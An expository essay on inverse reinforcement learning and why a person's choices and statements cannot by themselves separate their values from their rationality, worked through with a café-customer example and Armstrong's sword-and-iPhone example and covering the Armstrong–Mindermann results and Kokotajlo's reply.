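# What a person's words and choices together reveal about their values and rationality

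## What does it mean to split behaviour into values and rationality?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Economists do something similar, called revealed preference, when they infer what people prefer from what they buy. Both approaches face the difficulty that an observer sees only a person's choices, which depend on both the person's values and how well the person acts on them.

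A woman orders coffee rather than tea every morning. She orders coffee again late in the evening, then lies awake half the night. Most people would say that she likes coffee, that she also wants to sleep, and that she gives sleep too little weight when she orders in the evening. But she would place the same orders if she didn't mind lying awake, in which case the evening coffee would not be a mistake.

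A café owner who only wants to forecast her orders, to decide how many beans to buy, doesn't need to know what she values. An assistant that is supposed to help her does, because a perfect forecast only lets it reproduce what she would have done anyway, including the late coffee. To do better than she does, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that values carry over to new surroundings, where there may be no behaviour to copy, and that people can inspect them. Knowing her values is also different from sharing them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a robot that learns from a person's mornings that the person desires coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". The assistant should instead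 want her to get what she values.

### Policies, reward functions and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann formalised the problem. Their setting consists of situations, the actions open to the person in each, and a rule for which situation comes next. A *policy*, written π, is a rule for what the person does in every situation, including situations that never arise. (A policy can also cover what she says, but for now it covers only her orders.) A *reward function* R represents what she values by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all of her skill, bias and error. A *planner–reward pair* (p, R) is one proposed explanation of her behaviour. The pair is *compatible* with her policy if p(R) = π, that is, if a person with those values and that way of acting on them would do exactly what she does.

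Suppose a coffee is worth 0.5 to her, a tea 0.2, and a sleepless night −0.8, and that only evening coffee keeps her awake. Evening coffee is then worth 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 in total, so tea would be better. But suppose her planner counts anything that happens hours later at a quarter of its value. When she chooses, it values evening coffee at 0.5 − 0.8/4 = 0.3, which is more than tea. In the morning, coffee is worth more than tea with or without this discounting. This pair of values and planner produces coffee both times, so it is compatible with her behaviour, and it is roughly how an acquaintance would describe her.

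The formalism assumes that the observer knows a person's policy perfectly. Nobody knows a real person that well, but the assumption rules out missing data as the reason for any remaining doubt about her values. An observer who can already predict every order she will ever place learns nothing by watching her longer.

### Any values fit any behaviour

The first theorem in Armstrong and Mindermann is that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. So the café orders are compatible with loving coffee, hating it, or wanting to collect stamps but choosing actions that don't help her do it. The second half of the theorem fixes the planner instead of the reward function. Any planner that can produce π will produce it from some reward function. In particular, we can assume she is perfectly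 rational and still find values that fit her orders.

This ambiguity can lead an assistant to serve a person very badly. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and the best any policy could have achieved, measured by the same reward function. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann note that for any policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Her behaviour excludes no reward function, so that one might be hers.

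There are two reasons to doubt that this result matters. A planner that ignores its input is not a plausible model of a mind, and impossibility results that assume nothing tend to fail once someone adds a weak assumption. Whether weak assumptions are enough here depends on the rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann construct several *degenerate explanations*, which are compatible pairs that fit the behaviour perfectly but from which we can learn nothing credible about values.

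One way to split the woman's behaviour is to pair the *indifferent planner* from the proof with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account she values nothing, and she orders coffee because her planner produces that action whatever the reward.

The *greedy planner* takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Pair it with a reward function that gives 1 to any action she in fact takes and 0 to every other:

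R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise.

The action she chooses in each situation then scores highest by construction. On this account, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, so the evening coffee is a goal rather than a lapse.

The next pair uses the negative of a planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann define by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so −p flips the sign of the reward function and then plans as p does. The negative of the greedy planner is an anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Pairing it with −R_π, under which she hates everything she does, produces her policy again because the two minus signs cancel.

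The same trick works on any compatible pair, including the sensible one. If (p, R) explains her orders, then so does the *sign-flipped pair* (−p, −R), since (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. With the numbers above, coffee is now worth −0.5 to her, tea −0.2, and a sleepless night +0.8. She dislikes coffee more than tea, yet orders it every morning. In the evening coffee is the better choice because it keeps her awake, so the only order that looked like a mistake under the original pair is now the only one that gets her what she values, though by accident.

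All five explanations predict the same orders on every day of her life. But an assistant that accepted one of them and competently served the reward function in that explanation would act quite differently depending on which one it accepted.

| Explanation | What she values | Best drink in the morning | Best drink in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair | Coffee, and sleep more | Coffee | Tea |
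| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Either | Either |
| Greedy planner, R_π | Doing what she does | Coffee | Coffee |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | Not doing what she does | Tea | Tea |
| Sign-flipped sensible pair | Avoiding coffee, lying awake | Tea | Coffee |

With two drinks and two times of day there are four things an assistant could do, and between them the explanations recommend every one.

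### Simplicity does not remove them

The main result of the 2017 paper is that Occam's razor does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis, is the usual remedy when many hypotheses fit the data.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying p to R in a compatible pair produces the policy and takes only one short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Given a program for the policy, a few more lines produce a planner that ignores its input and returns that policy, paired with a zero reward function. A few different lines produce R_π and a search for its maximum, and adding two minus signs turns that pair into the anti-greedy version. All three pairs are therefore close to the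 minimum complexity. Because the anti-greedy pair is about as complex as the sensible pair it came from, simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the sensible pair the shortest code. The proof therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the operations just described (apply a planner, negate a pair, wrap up a policy) add only a few bits. This assumption is hard to object to, although what makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open question.

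A further conjecture, with only informal support, is that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, so that Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. A sensible account of a person has to specify how large each bias is as well as list the biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the account would need to get that difference right. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and within one person depending on the order of the questions, which suggests that the account contains information that is not in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thousands of years of thought about human rationality have produced no simple recipe, though they concede that this is suggestive rather than proof. The argument does not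 depend on the conjecture, because if it is false, the sensible pair only ties with the degenerate ones, which still leaves the question open.

Other measures of simplicity do little better. Counting running time as well as program length does not rule out the indifferent pair, nor does it rule out the greedy pairs if planners may read the code of a reward function. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the zero reward, and limiting that of the planner alone favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the three simplest pairs, but it allows hybrids that are indifferent in some situations and greedy in others. It also fails to exclude the sign-flipped pair, whose planner and reward are as complex as the originals. Rohin Shah was more cautious in his note to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a shorter treatment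 by Armstrong. He observed that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, and he took it as only suggestive about the complexity penalties used in machine learning practice.

### Normative assumptions

To get any further, an observer has to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about the planner or the reward function that separates pairs predicting the same behaviour. Nobody can learn this assumption from behaviour, because the pairs agree on every action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing her policy given some reward function depends on the prior probability of each planner, which her behaviour does not supply.

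People make such assumptions constantly. Her friends agree that the late coffee is a lapse. The theorem applies to them as much as to a machine, so they must share premises that did not come from watching her. The result is encouraging in this respect, because usable assumptions evidently exist.

A commenter under Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious examples would be enough to identify a person's values. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that this one case rules out both the sign-flipped values and the zero reward. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but worried that an enormous number would remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one. Adding clear examples until only good candidates remained would then amount to writing the answer by hand. The commenter replied that each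 example rules out many bad candidates at once, and they did not settle the matter. They may both be right about the numbers, but the sandwich is evidence only if we already assume that making it was a competent choice. That is a normative assumption, so the example doesn't show that we can do without such assumptions, even if it shows how natural they can be.

Looking inside a person's head can separate their values from their rationality only with an assumption about what the parts of their decision procedure represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same call. An observer who could follow her decision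 procedure could tell them apart, because in the first case she relies on the cards and in the second on his behaviour. But this works only if the parts of the procedure are labelled correctly, and since neurons have no labels, the observer would have to assume what they represent.

### When the planner is known

The most common normative assumption is to fix the planner, usually by supposing that people choose optimally, or optimally with some random error. Several reward functions will generally still fit the behaviour, but this ambiguity is much milder than the one that arises when the planner is also unknown, and researchers knew about it well before 2017.

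Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why a person's choices may not identify their reward function. The first is a matter of units. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no optimal choice in any environment, and they treat this as no more important than the difference between dollars and cents. The second is that a given environment may not offer the choices that would distinguish one reward function from another. A woman may order coffee for the taste or for the caffeine, and her order can't show which unless the café also serves decaf. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set up environments freely needs only a small number of them, growing logarithmically, to recover an optimal agent's reward function as fully as possible. The exception is a constant reward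 function, which no experiment can rule out because it makes every policy optimal. They exclude this case by definition.

The decaf experiment can't identify her values if the planner is unknown. If she refuses the decaf, a greedy pair explains the refusal by rewarding it, and the sign-flipped pair explains it as another mistake. Other experiments wouldn't help, because these degenerate pairs exist for any policy, and a policy already specifies what she would do in every environment an experimenter could devise.

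Fixing the planner helps only if it is the right one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which reward functions remain consistent with a person's behaviour under each of the standard planners. One of these planners assumes that people make random errors but pick better options more often. If that is true of the person and the environment stays the same, the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because all the reward functions left rank every possible policy in the same order. Any change in the dynamics or in the weight given to later rewards removes that guarantee. Recovering the ranking also requires the planner to be right about everything except the amount of noise. The woman in the café makes the same mistake every night when she has her evening coffee, so a model that allows only for random errors would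 imply that she values it.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) present a more recent result about an observer who knows nearly everything about the planner. They study a person who is learning by trial which option is best and may misperceive the outcomes. Suppose 80 per cent of a café's coffees and 60 per cent of its teas are good, but the customer notices only half of the good cups. To her, 40 per cent of the coffees and 30 per cent of the teas seem good. She will then order exactly as a clear-sighted customer would in a worse café where those were the true rates. The observer sees her orders but never the quality of the cups, so even an endless record would not change the relative odds of the two explanations.

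An observer can detect some biases by intervening. Suppose the customer has confirmation bias and explains away bad cups of a drink she already believes in. The observer can serve her several bad coffees in a row. A customer without the bias will give up on coffee, while a biased one who is sufficiently convinced it is good will keep ordering it. The observer can't use this test to identify the woman who misses half the good cups, because she registers bad ones as accurately as anyone. Even for confirmation bias, the test works because Biechy and colleagues fix in advance how both customers learn and choose, leaving only the distortion unknown.

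## Does it help simply to record speech as well as choices?

Suppose one evening a friend asks the woman in the café which drink she would rather have, given that she hopes to sleep. She says "I prefer tea" and then orders coffee. We can't tell from her orders alone whether the evening coffee is a lapse or exactly what she wants, but her answer seems to show that it is a lapse.

Whether recording speech helps depends on what the observer assumes about it. An observer who treats a person's statement about her values as just another action learns nothing more about those values from it. If the observer assumes the statement is true, it rules out all the degenerate explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann construct, though slightly altered versions of them still fit her words and choices.

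### Speech as more behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's setting allows any finite list of actions, so the list can include sentences up to some maximum length as well as drinks. A situation can include everything that happened before it, so her reply can depend on what her friend asked a minute ago. Her policy π then contains an order for every visit to the counter and a reply to every question anyone might ask her. It still assigns an action to each situation, so the theorem that any values fit any behaviour applies.

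The degenerate pairs easily account for what she says, too. The indifferent planner returns "I prefer tea" when a friend asks, just as it returns coffee at the counter, and the reward is still zero everywhere, so she values nothing. R_π, which rewards her for doing whatever she does, now gives 1 to saying "I prefer tea" and 0 to every other reply. The greedy planner with R_π implies that she says it because she likes saying it, while the anti-greedy planner with −R_π implies that she says it because she hates saying it.

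In the sign-flipped pair, her speech goes wrong in the same way as her orders. Suppose that on the sensible account, telling her friend "I prefer tea" is worth 0.1 to her, perhaps because the friend might then talk her out of the coffee, and saying "I prefer coffee" is worth −0.1. Flipping the signs makes "I prefer coffee" the reply she wants to give, but she still says "I prefer tea". If her friend asks whether she meant it, she wants to say no but says yes.

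In a 2019 discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that an explanation should have to fit people's remarks as well as their choices, such as an admission that a more rational person would be exercising instead of watching television. A person's protest that they do have values would then rule out the zero reward. Armstrong replied that a claim is a speech act, and that the observer needs a further assumption to know whether it is true. The indifferent planner can produce the protest just as it can produce any other action, so the protest alone does not rule out the zero reward.

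Asking more questions doesn't help either. *Normative assumptions*, a blog post in the same line of work, considers training a system to discount lies by using a database of statements that people have labelled false or misleading. But the labels are statements too, so they are more actions that the theorem covers. If the speaker supplies them, they are no better evidence than the speaker saying "I am telling the truth". If other people supply them, the system is using some people's opinions and biases to assess those of others.

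### Assuming that her statements are true

The *true-statement assumption* is that people's statements about their values are true of their reward function. It is a normative assumption because it distinguishes between pairs that predict exactly the same words.

To apply it, we have to decide what "I prefer tea" is about. A reward function assigns numbers to acts, so the sentence could compare two drinks or two orders. We'll assume it compares the drinks. To exclude the effect of ordering, we can imagine two evenings on which a waiter brings her a drink she didn't ask for, tea on one and coffee on the other, and add up everything that matters to her until morning. With the numbers used earlier, the evening with tea is worth 0.2 and the one with coffee is worth 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so her statement is true on the sensible account.

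The sentence is false on all the degenerate accounts. If her reward is zero everywhere, both evenings are worth nothing and she has no preference. R_π gives 1 to each thing she does on either evening, so the evenings tie under both R_π and −R_π. If the signs of her sensible values are flipped, the evening with coffee is worth 0.3 and the one with tea −0.2, so she prefers coffee. One true sentence therefore rules out even the sign-flipped pair, which Occam's razor could not.

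But the sentence rules out these pairs only because of their reward functions, which are easy to repair. The repairs below are deductions from the theorem, not a published result. Let V, her stated values, be a reward function with values between −1 and 1 that makes everything she has said about her values true.

The simplest repair pairs the indifferent planner with V. This planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, so it still produces all her orders and replies. On this account she prefers tea, but her preference has no influence on anything she does. Her statement "I prefer tea" is true only by coincidence, since the planner would produce it even if she hated tea.

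An assistant that accepted this explanation might serve her well when it comes to tea, because V contains what she said. But it would learn nothing about her values from her choices, because the indifferent planner produces the same policy from any reward function that makes her statements true. If she has told us only that she prefers tea, she may also care deeply about collecting stamps, and a lifetime of coffee orders would not rule that out.

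The other repair keeps the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and adds a small multiple of her stated values to the reward for doing what she does:

R(s, a) = R_π(s, a) + εV(s, a).

The action she in fact takes has a reward of 1 + εV, which is at least 1 − ε because V is never below −1. Any other action has a reward of εV, which is at most ε. The greedy planner therefore chooses the action she takes whenever 1 − ε is greater than ε, that is, whenever ε is below one half. (Some rewards are now slightly above 1, but dividing all of them by 1 + ε brings them back into range and changes no comparison.)

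Let ε be 0.1 and let V be her sensible values. At the counter in the evening, coffee has an immediate reward of 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 and tea only 0.02, so she orders coffee. Now suppose the waiter brings the drink, and count the drink and the night as one act each. The evening with tea is worth 1.02 + 1 = 2.02, and the one with coffee 1.05 + 0.92 = 1.97. She slightly prefers tea, so her statement is true. But an assistant that accepted this reward function would advise her to order coffee, because ordering coffee is worth 1.97 in total and ordering tea only 0.02 + 1 = 1.02.

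The same repair works for the anti-greedy planner if its reward is −R_π + εV, with the same limit on ε. Under this interpretation, she would rather have tea, and she hates placing whatever order she places.

### What else she could say

She can rule out the repaired greedy pair by saying more. She could say "Tonight I should order tea", which is about the order rather than the drink and is false if ordering coffee is worth 1.97 to her. She could also say how strong her preferences are, for example that she would mind lying awake more than changing her order. That contradicts a reward function in which the penalty for changing her order is 1 and the penalty for lying awake is 0.8ε, which is less than 0.4. Or she could say that she doesn't value ordering coffee for its own sake.

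The repaired anti-greedy pair is consistent with her saying "Tonight I should order tea", because under that pair any order she doesn't place is better than the one she does. It is inconsistent with her approving of any of her own choices. The table shows which of three statements would be true under each explanation, where V stands for her sensible values.

| Explanation | "Tonight I prefer tea" | "Tonight I should order tea" | "I was right to order coffee this morning" |
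|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair | True | True | True |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | False | False | False |
| Greedy planner, R_π | False | False | True |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | False | True | False |
| Sign-flipped sensible pair | False | False | False |
| Greedy planner, R_π + εV | True | False | True |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π + εV | True | True | False |
| Indifferent planner, V | True | True | True |

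No statement about her values can rule out the indifferent planner, because it can be paired with any reward function consistent with the statements. "I order coffee because I like it" would rule it out, but the true-statement assumption doesn't cover statements about how she decides.

Most people sometimes value an act for its own sake, so we can't rule out all the greedy repairs by assuming that nobody does. A comment under *Normative assumptions* points out that even a person who repeatedly loses money through inconsistent choices could be acting rationally if they enjoyed making those choices. We call such behaviour a bias because we don't think people care about that sort of thing. The post imagines a buyer who offers less for a product in three settings. In one, the buyer has just heard an irrelevant low number. In another, the vendor has insulted the buyer, and in the third, the insult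 and the sale are being broadcast to the world. The low offer looks like a mistake in the first setting and quite reasonable in the last, where the buyer may value refusing to reward the vendor. So an observer would need to know which acts a person values for their own sake.

Her statements also can't all be true together. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, a policy includes what a person does when someone manipulates or coerces them. In some situation a threat or a drug would make her say that she prefers coffee in the evening, and no reward function makes both that and what she told her friend true. The observer has to decide which statements count, but can't tell from her policy alone, since it contains both.

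### Whether simplicity removes the repaired pairs

Adding her stated values to a degenerate pair makes it longer, but not by enough for Occam's razor to favour the sensible pair. Suppose the sensible pair is (p, R) and her statements are true of R. A short program can work out her policy by applying p to R, wrap the policy in an indifferent planner, and leave R unchanged. Another can build R_π from the policy, add a quarter of R, and attach the greedy planner. In a reasonable programming language, each of these steps takes a few extra bits, however complex she is. The repaired pairs are therefore never much more complex than the sensible one, though this too is a deduction from the original argument rather than a published result. In his first, informal version of that argument, Armstrong observed that complexity can move between the planner and the reward function without increasing the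 total. The same holds here, even though some of the complexity has to stay in the reward function.

Simplicity also favours stated values that include as little as her statements allow. If she has said only that she prefers tea, a reward function that gives 1 to tea and 0 to everything else makes her statement true and takes about one line of code. This function gives no value to sleep, and Occam's razor would leave sleep and everything else she cares about out of V until she mentioned them.

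### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for his forecasts of AI progress, argued in 2019 that Occam's razor may be sufficient after all. He accepted that the degenerate pairs are simple, but not that the sensible pair is any more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann build their degenerate pairs from the policy, so a program for such a pair has to contain a program for the policy. Suppose that the shortest way to generate the woman's policy is to write down her values and her planner, then apply the planner to the values. Then each degenerate pair consists of the sensible pair plus some extra code, and a search that tries shorter programs first will find the sensible pair before any of them. The same would be true of the repaired pairs. Kokotajlo called this supposition the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. He claimed only that the paper had given little reason to reject it, and he suspected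 that Occam's razor fails for other reasons.

The paper conjectures that the sensible pair is more complex, partly because an account of human biases requires so much detail. Kokotajlo answered that the policy is also complex, since a large and messy brain generates it in a very varied world, and that what matters is whether the pair or the policy is more complex. The paper also cites the long failure to find a simple recipe for separating people's values from their biases. Kokotajlo replied that physicists have not found a complete theory either, and few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

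Kokotajlo also compared the way a physicist explains the history of the universe, by a set of laws and some initial conditions, with the way an observer explains a policy, by a planner and a reward function. Physics has degenerate explanations too. The initial conditions might be an empty void, with a single law that specifies everything that happens, or they might be the entire history, with laws that do nothing. Kokotajlo thought that if Armstrong and Mindermann's argument worked, it would also show that Occam's razor can't identify the laws of nature, and he expected most philosophers of science to be unimpressed.

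*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a reason for treating uncertainty about values differently from uncertainty about physics. A theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity requires makes the same predictions as Einstein's. No observation will ever change the relative probability of the two theories, but this does no harm, because an engineer can use either. Two accounts of a person's values can also predict the same behaviour, but an assistant that serves one of them may do something terrible by the standards of the other. A reader gave the example of an assistant that infers that people want heroin, since those who try it go on to want it, and treats everyone else's abstinence as a mistake.

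Kokotajlo answered this kind of point by saying that scientists want more than predictions. They also ask what would have happened if, say, someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. To answer, they change the initial conditions and apply the same laws. If the only law is that the actual history happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, and posting the codes appears perfectly safe. Another commenter thought that a good enough predictor could answer the question without separating laws from conditions, by continuing a record in which someone had posted the codes. Still, Kokotajlo seems right that a physicist can care about separating laws from conditions as well as about the forecast.

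A commenter in the same discussion raised a different objection to the analogy, which is harder to answer. A law of nature applies at every moment, so the history of the universe contains an enormous number of examples of one state leading to the next. A planner turns a reward function into a whole policy, and the woman has only one policy, so an observer sees one output of her planner and never sees the input. To learn how her planner works, we would need to know what she would do if she had other values.

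*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes roughly this remedy for inverse reinforcement learning: collect behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known or someone can label it, and learn from those examples how behaviour relates to reward. The learner then has many inputs and outputs, whereas the café observer has one output. For a person's own values, though, the labels would presumably have to come from what the person says, which again requires assuming that those statements are true. The examples also help with a new task only if the planner works the same way there, which an indifferent planner need not do.

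### How much extra information the sensible pair contains

Armstrong and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about biases. A planner–reward pair lets one calculate how far each choice falls short of the best one available. Under the sensible pair, the shortfall is zero for the woman's morning coffee and 0.5 for her evening coffee. The calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the shortfall is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs and the same at every step for the anti-greedy pair. Armstrong argued that a program for the sensible pair must therefore hold enough information to generate both her policy and a long, irregular list of shortfalls. He compared it to a compressed file that unpacks into two detailed pictures, which must be larger than a file containing only one of them unless the second is easy to work out from the first.

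Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what is in dispute. If the shortest program for her policy already contains her values and her planner, the shortfalls can be derived from it with almost no extra code. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but said that someone would have to show it, and that the failure to find a simple route from policies to biases was evidence against it. That evidence seems weak, because a short program can be extremely hard to find and can take impractically long to run. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if nobody ever found a usable method.

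A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, raised a similar doubt in a published review. The draft assumed that the information about biases remains complex even for someone who knows the policy, which the reviewer called a strong assumption without justification. The reviewer also noticed that the number of pairs counted as "among the simplest" grew exponentially with a constant for which the draft gave no upper limit. The authors' explanation persuaded the reviewer that the assumption was reasonable. But the draft had used it to prove a theorem, and the paper now offers the claim only as an informal conjecture.

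Recording speech makes Kokotajlo's hypothesis somewhat more likely to be true. When the woman says the next morning that she shouldn't have had that coffee, her policy contains her own verdict on the choice. With enough such remarks, a program might be able to derive many of her shortfalls from her policy instead of storing them separately. It would need a rule for inferring her values from her words, because the policy contains her command of English only as a pattern of sounds. It would also need a rule for choosing among her verdicts when they conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann thought that such conflicts prevent us from simply adopting people's assessments of their own rationality.

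Even if the hypothesis is true, the sensible pair may be only slightly more probable than its rivals. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so a rival that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the sensible pair's probability, and one that is two bits longer starts with a quarter. More observation doesn't improve the odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. One of Kokotajlo's critics argued that if many pairs are about equally simple, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the correct one to be the simplest. Kokotajlo replied that a theory with a pointless twist added is always nearly as simple as the original, yet scientists still prefer the original. This is a good reply for rivals that consist of the sensible pair plus a twist, as they all would under his hypothesis, but it doesn't help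 to establish the hypothesis itself.

Kokotajlo also gave an example in which simplicity counts against believing what people say. A man professes concern for the poor, but he gives little, gives it where others will notice, and chooses ineffective charities. Perhaps he does care, and a separate bias explains each of these failings. Or perhaps he wants other people, and himself, to believe that he cares. Both accounts fit everything he does and says, but the second is much simpler. Kokotajlo noted that a single case could at most disprove his hypothesis, and he didn't think this one did. The true-statement assumption requires the first account, so an observer who relies on both that assumption and simplicity has to choose between them here.

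## What follows if one planner produces both words and choices?

Assuming that the woman's statements are true restricts her reward function but not her planner, which is why nothing she could say about her values would rule out the indifferent planner. An observer could try to restrict the planner as well by making the *shared planner* assumption, which is that one planner, with the same strengths and faults, produces both a person's utterances and their choices. Someone who is good at getting what they want is probably also good at saying what they want to say, and someone who always chose the opposite of what they wanted would presumably also say the opposite of what they meant. Nobody could establish the shared planner assumption from behaviour alone, so it is another normative assumption.

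### The sword and the iPhone

Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* works through a small example. A man receives a gift, which is equally likely to be a sword or an iPhone. He then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". His reward function has four weights, any of which can be negative:

- α is how much more he values getting the sword than getting the iPhone.
- β is how much more he values saying that he is happy than saying that he is unhappy, whichever gift he has.
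- γ is an amount to add to β if he has the sword.
- δ is an amount to add to β if he has the iPhone.

The weights β, γ and δ measure how much he likes or dislikes saying the two sentences, treated as sounds with no meaning. A man who likes to seem grateful for anything has a positive β. One who prefers the sword and likes to tell the truth has a positive γ and a negative δ.

Armstrong allows only two planners, the fully rational planner p and its negative −p, which always does the worst thing available. Suppose we know that the man says he is happy when he gets the sword and unhappy when he gets the iPhone. If he has the sword, saying that he is happy earns him β + γ more than saying the opposite. If he has the iPhone, it earns him β + δ more. A rational man says whichever is worth more, so under p

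β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0.

An anti-rational man says whichever is worth less, so under −p both inequalities are reversed:

β + γ ≤ 0 and β + δ ≥ 0.

Neither condition contains α, because he didn't choose his gift. He may therefore prefer either gift under either planner. If we ignore ties and assume he has no general preference between the sentences (β = 0), there are four possibilities.

| | Prefers the sword (α > 0) | Prefers the iPhone (α < 0) |
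|---|---|---|
| Rational planner p | Tells the truth | Lies about both gifts |
| Anti-rational planner −p | Tries to lie and fails | Tries to tell the truth and fails |

Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that expressions of regret carry true information about a person's reward. This is a version of the true-statement assumption, which here means that α cannot be negative. It rules out the right-hand column, which includes the sign-flipped version of the honest sword-lover, a man who tries to tell the truth and fails. We now know which gift the man values, but not whether he is rational. He might still be an anti-rational man who loves the sword, wants to hide that he does, and fails every time he tries to lie about it.

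### Adding a choice

We can't rule out that the man is a would-be liar, because he has only talked. Armstrong therefore lets him take actions that raise or lower the chance of getting the sword. Suppose one button makes the sword more likely and another makes the iPhone more likely. If he presses a button and later says, truthfully, that he wanted the sword, we can tell from the button he chose whether he acts on what he values. His planner is p if he pressed the sword button and −p if he pressed the iPhone button.

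This assumes that he cares much more about the gift than about what he will say afterwards. Suppose γ is 0.2, so that a man with the sword earns 0.2 by saying he is happy, while a man with the iPhone earns nothing by saying he is unhappy. If he preferred the iPhone by only 0.1, a rational planner would still press the sword button, because the 0.2 he would earn by speaking is more than the 0.1 he would lose on the gift. We'll ignore such cases.

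### Four signs

We can write every explanation of the man's behaviour with four signs, each +1 or −1. This notation elaborates on Armstrong's example and does not appear in his post.

- r is +1 if he values the sword more and −1 if he values the iPhone more.
- a is +1 if he acts well and −1 if he acts perversely, always pressing the button that serves him worse.
- q is +1 if he speaks effectively and −1 if he always says the opposite of what he wants to say.
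- t is +1 if he wants to tell the truth about his preference and −1 if he wants to mislead.

Let A be +1 if he presses the sword button and −1 if he presses the iPhone button. Let U be +1 if he says that he prefers the sword and −1 if he says that he prefers the iPhone. (Being happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone both count as saying that he prefers the sword.) Then

A = a·r and U = q·t·r.

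The product t·r is the gift he wants to name, and q determines whether he succeeds in naming it.

Each of the four possible observations fits exactly four of the sixteen combinations of signs. Both r and q can take either sign, and the choice then requires a = A·r, while the utterance requires t = U·q·r. The table lists the explanations for a man who says he prefers the sword. The explanations for a man who says he prefers the iPhone are the same, with the gifts swapped throughout.

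| Button pressed | Values more | Acts | Speaks | Wants to | Shared planner? | Statement true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Sword | Well | Effectively | Tell the truth | Yes | Yes |
| Sword | Sword | Well | Perversely | Mislead | No | Yes |
| Sword | iPhone | Perversely | Perversely | Tell the truth | Yes | No |
| Sword | iPhone | Perversely | Effectively | Mislead | No | No |
| iPhone | Sword | Perversely | Effectively | Tell the truth | No | Yes |
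| iPhone | Sword | Perversely | Perversely | Mislead | Yes | Yes |
| iPhone | iPhone | Well | Effectively | Mislead | Yes | No |
| iPhone | iPhone | Well | Perversely | Tell the truth | No | No |

In this notation a shared planner means that q = a. Multiplying the choice by the utterance then gives

A·U = (a·r)·(a·t·r) = t,

because a and r each appear twice and cancel. So if his words match his choice, he wants to tell the truth, and if they don't, he wants to mislead. The match tells us nothing about which gift he values or how well he pursues it. Two explanations remain for each observation, and they are always a planner–reward pair and its sign flip. Reversing his whole reward function reverses r. It also reverses the sentence he wants to say, but since his preference has reversed too, an honest man stays honest.

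One more assumption is usually enough to choose between the two.

| Added to a shared planner | Words and choice agree | Words and choice disagree |
|---|---|---|
| His statement is true | He values the gift he names and acts well | He values the gift he names, acts perversely, and tried to lie |
| He is rational | He values the gift he names | He values the gift he chooses and is lying |
| He wants to tell the truth | He may value either gift | No explanation is left |

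The same disagreement is therefore evidence of perverse action if we trust what he says, and of lying if we trust what he does.

The *honest-intent assumption* in the last row is that people want their statements to be true, whether or not they succeed. With a shared planner, it predicts that a person's words and choices will agree. If they disagree, at least one of the two assumptions, honest intent or the shared planner, is false. Assuming that the person is rational, or that his statement is true, can't be refuted this way, since each leaves an explanation for whatever he does. But honest intent does not help to identify his values, because a person who wants to be honest and gets everything backwards is just as consistent as one who gets everything right.

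If we already trust what the man says, a shared planner settles only whether he said something true out of honesty or through a failed lie. His true statement already gives r = U, and his choice then gives a = A·U, whether or not he speaks as well as he acts. A shared planner matters more if we instead start by assuming that he acts well. His choice then shows what he values, but without a shared planner, a false statement could be either a lie or a clumsy attempt at the truth.

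### Planners that speak well and act badly

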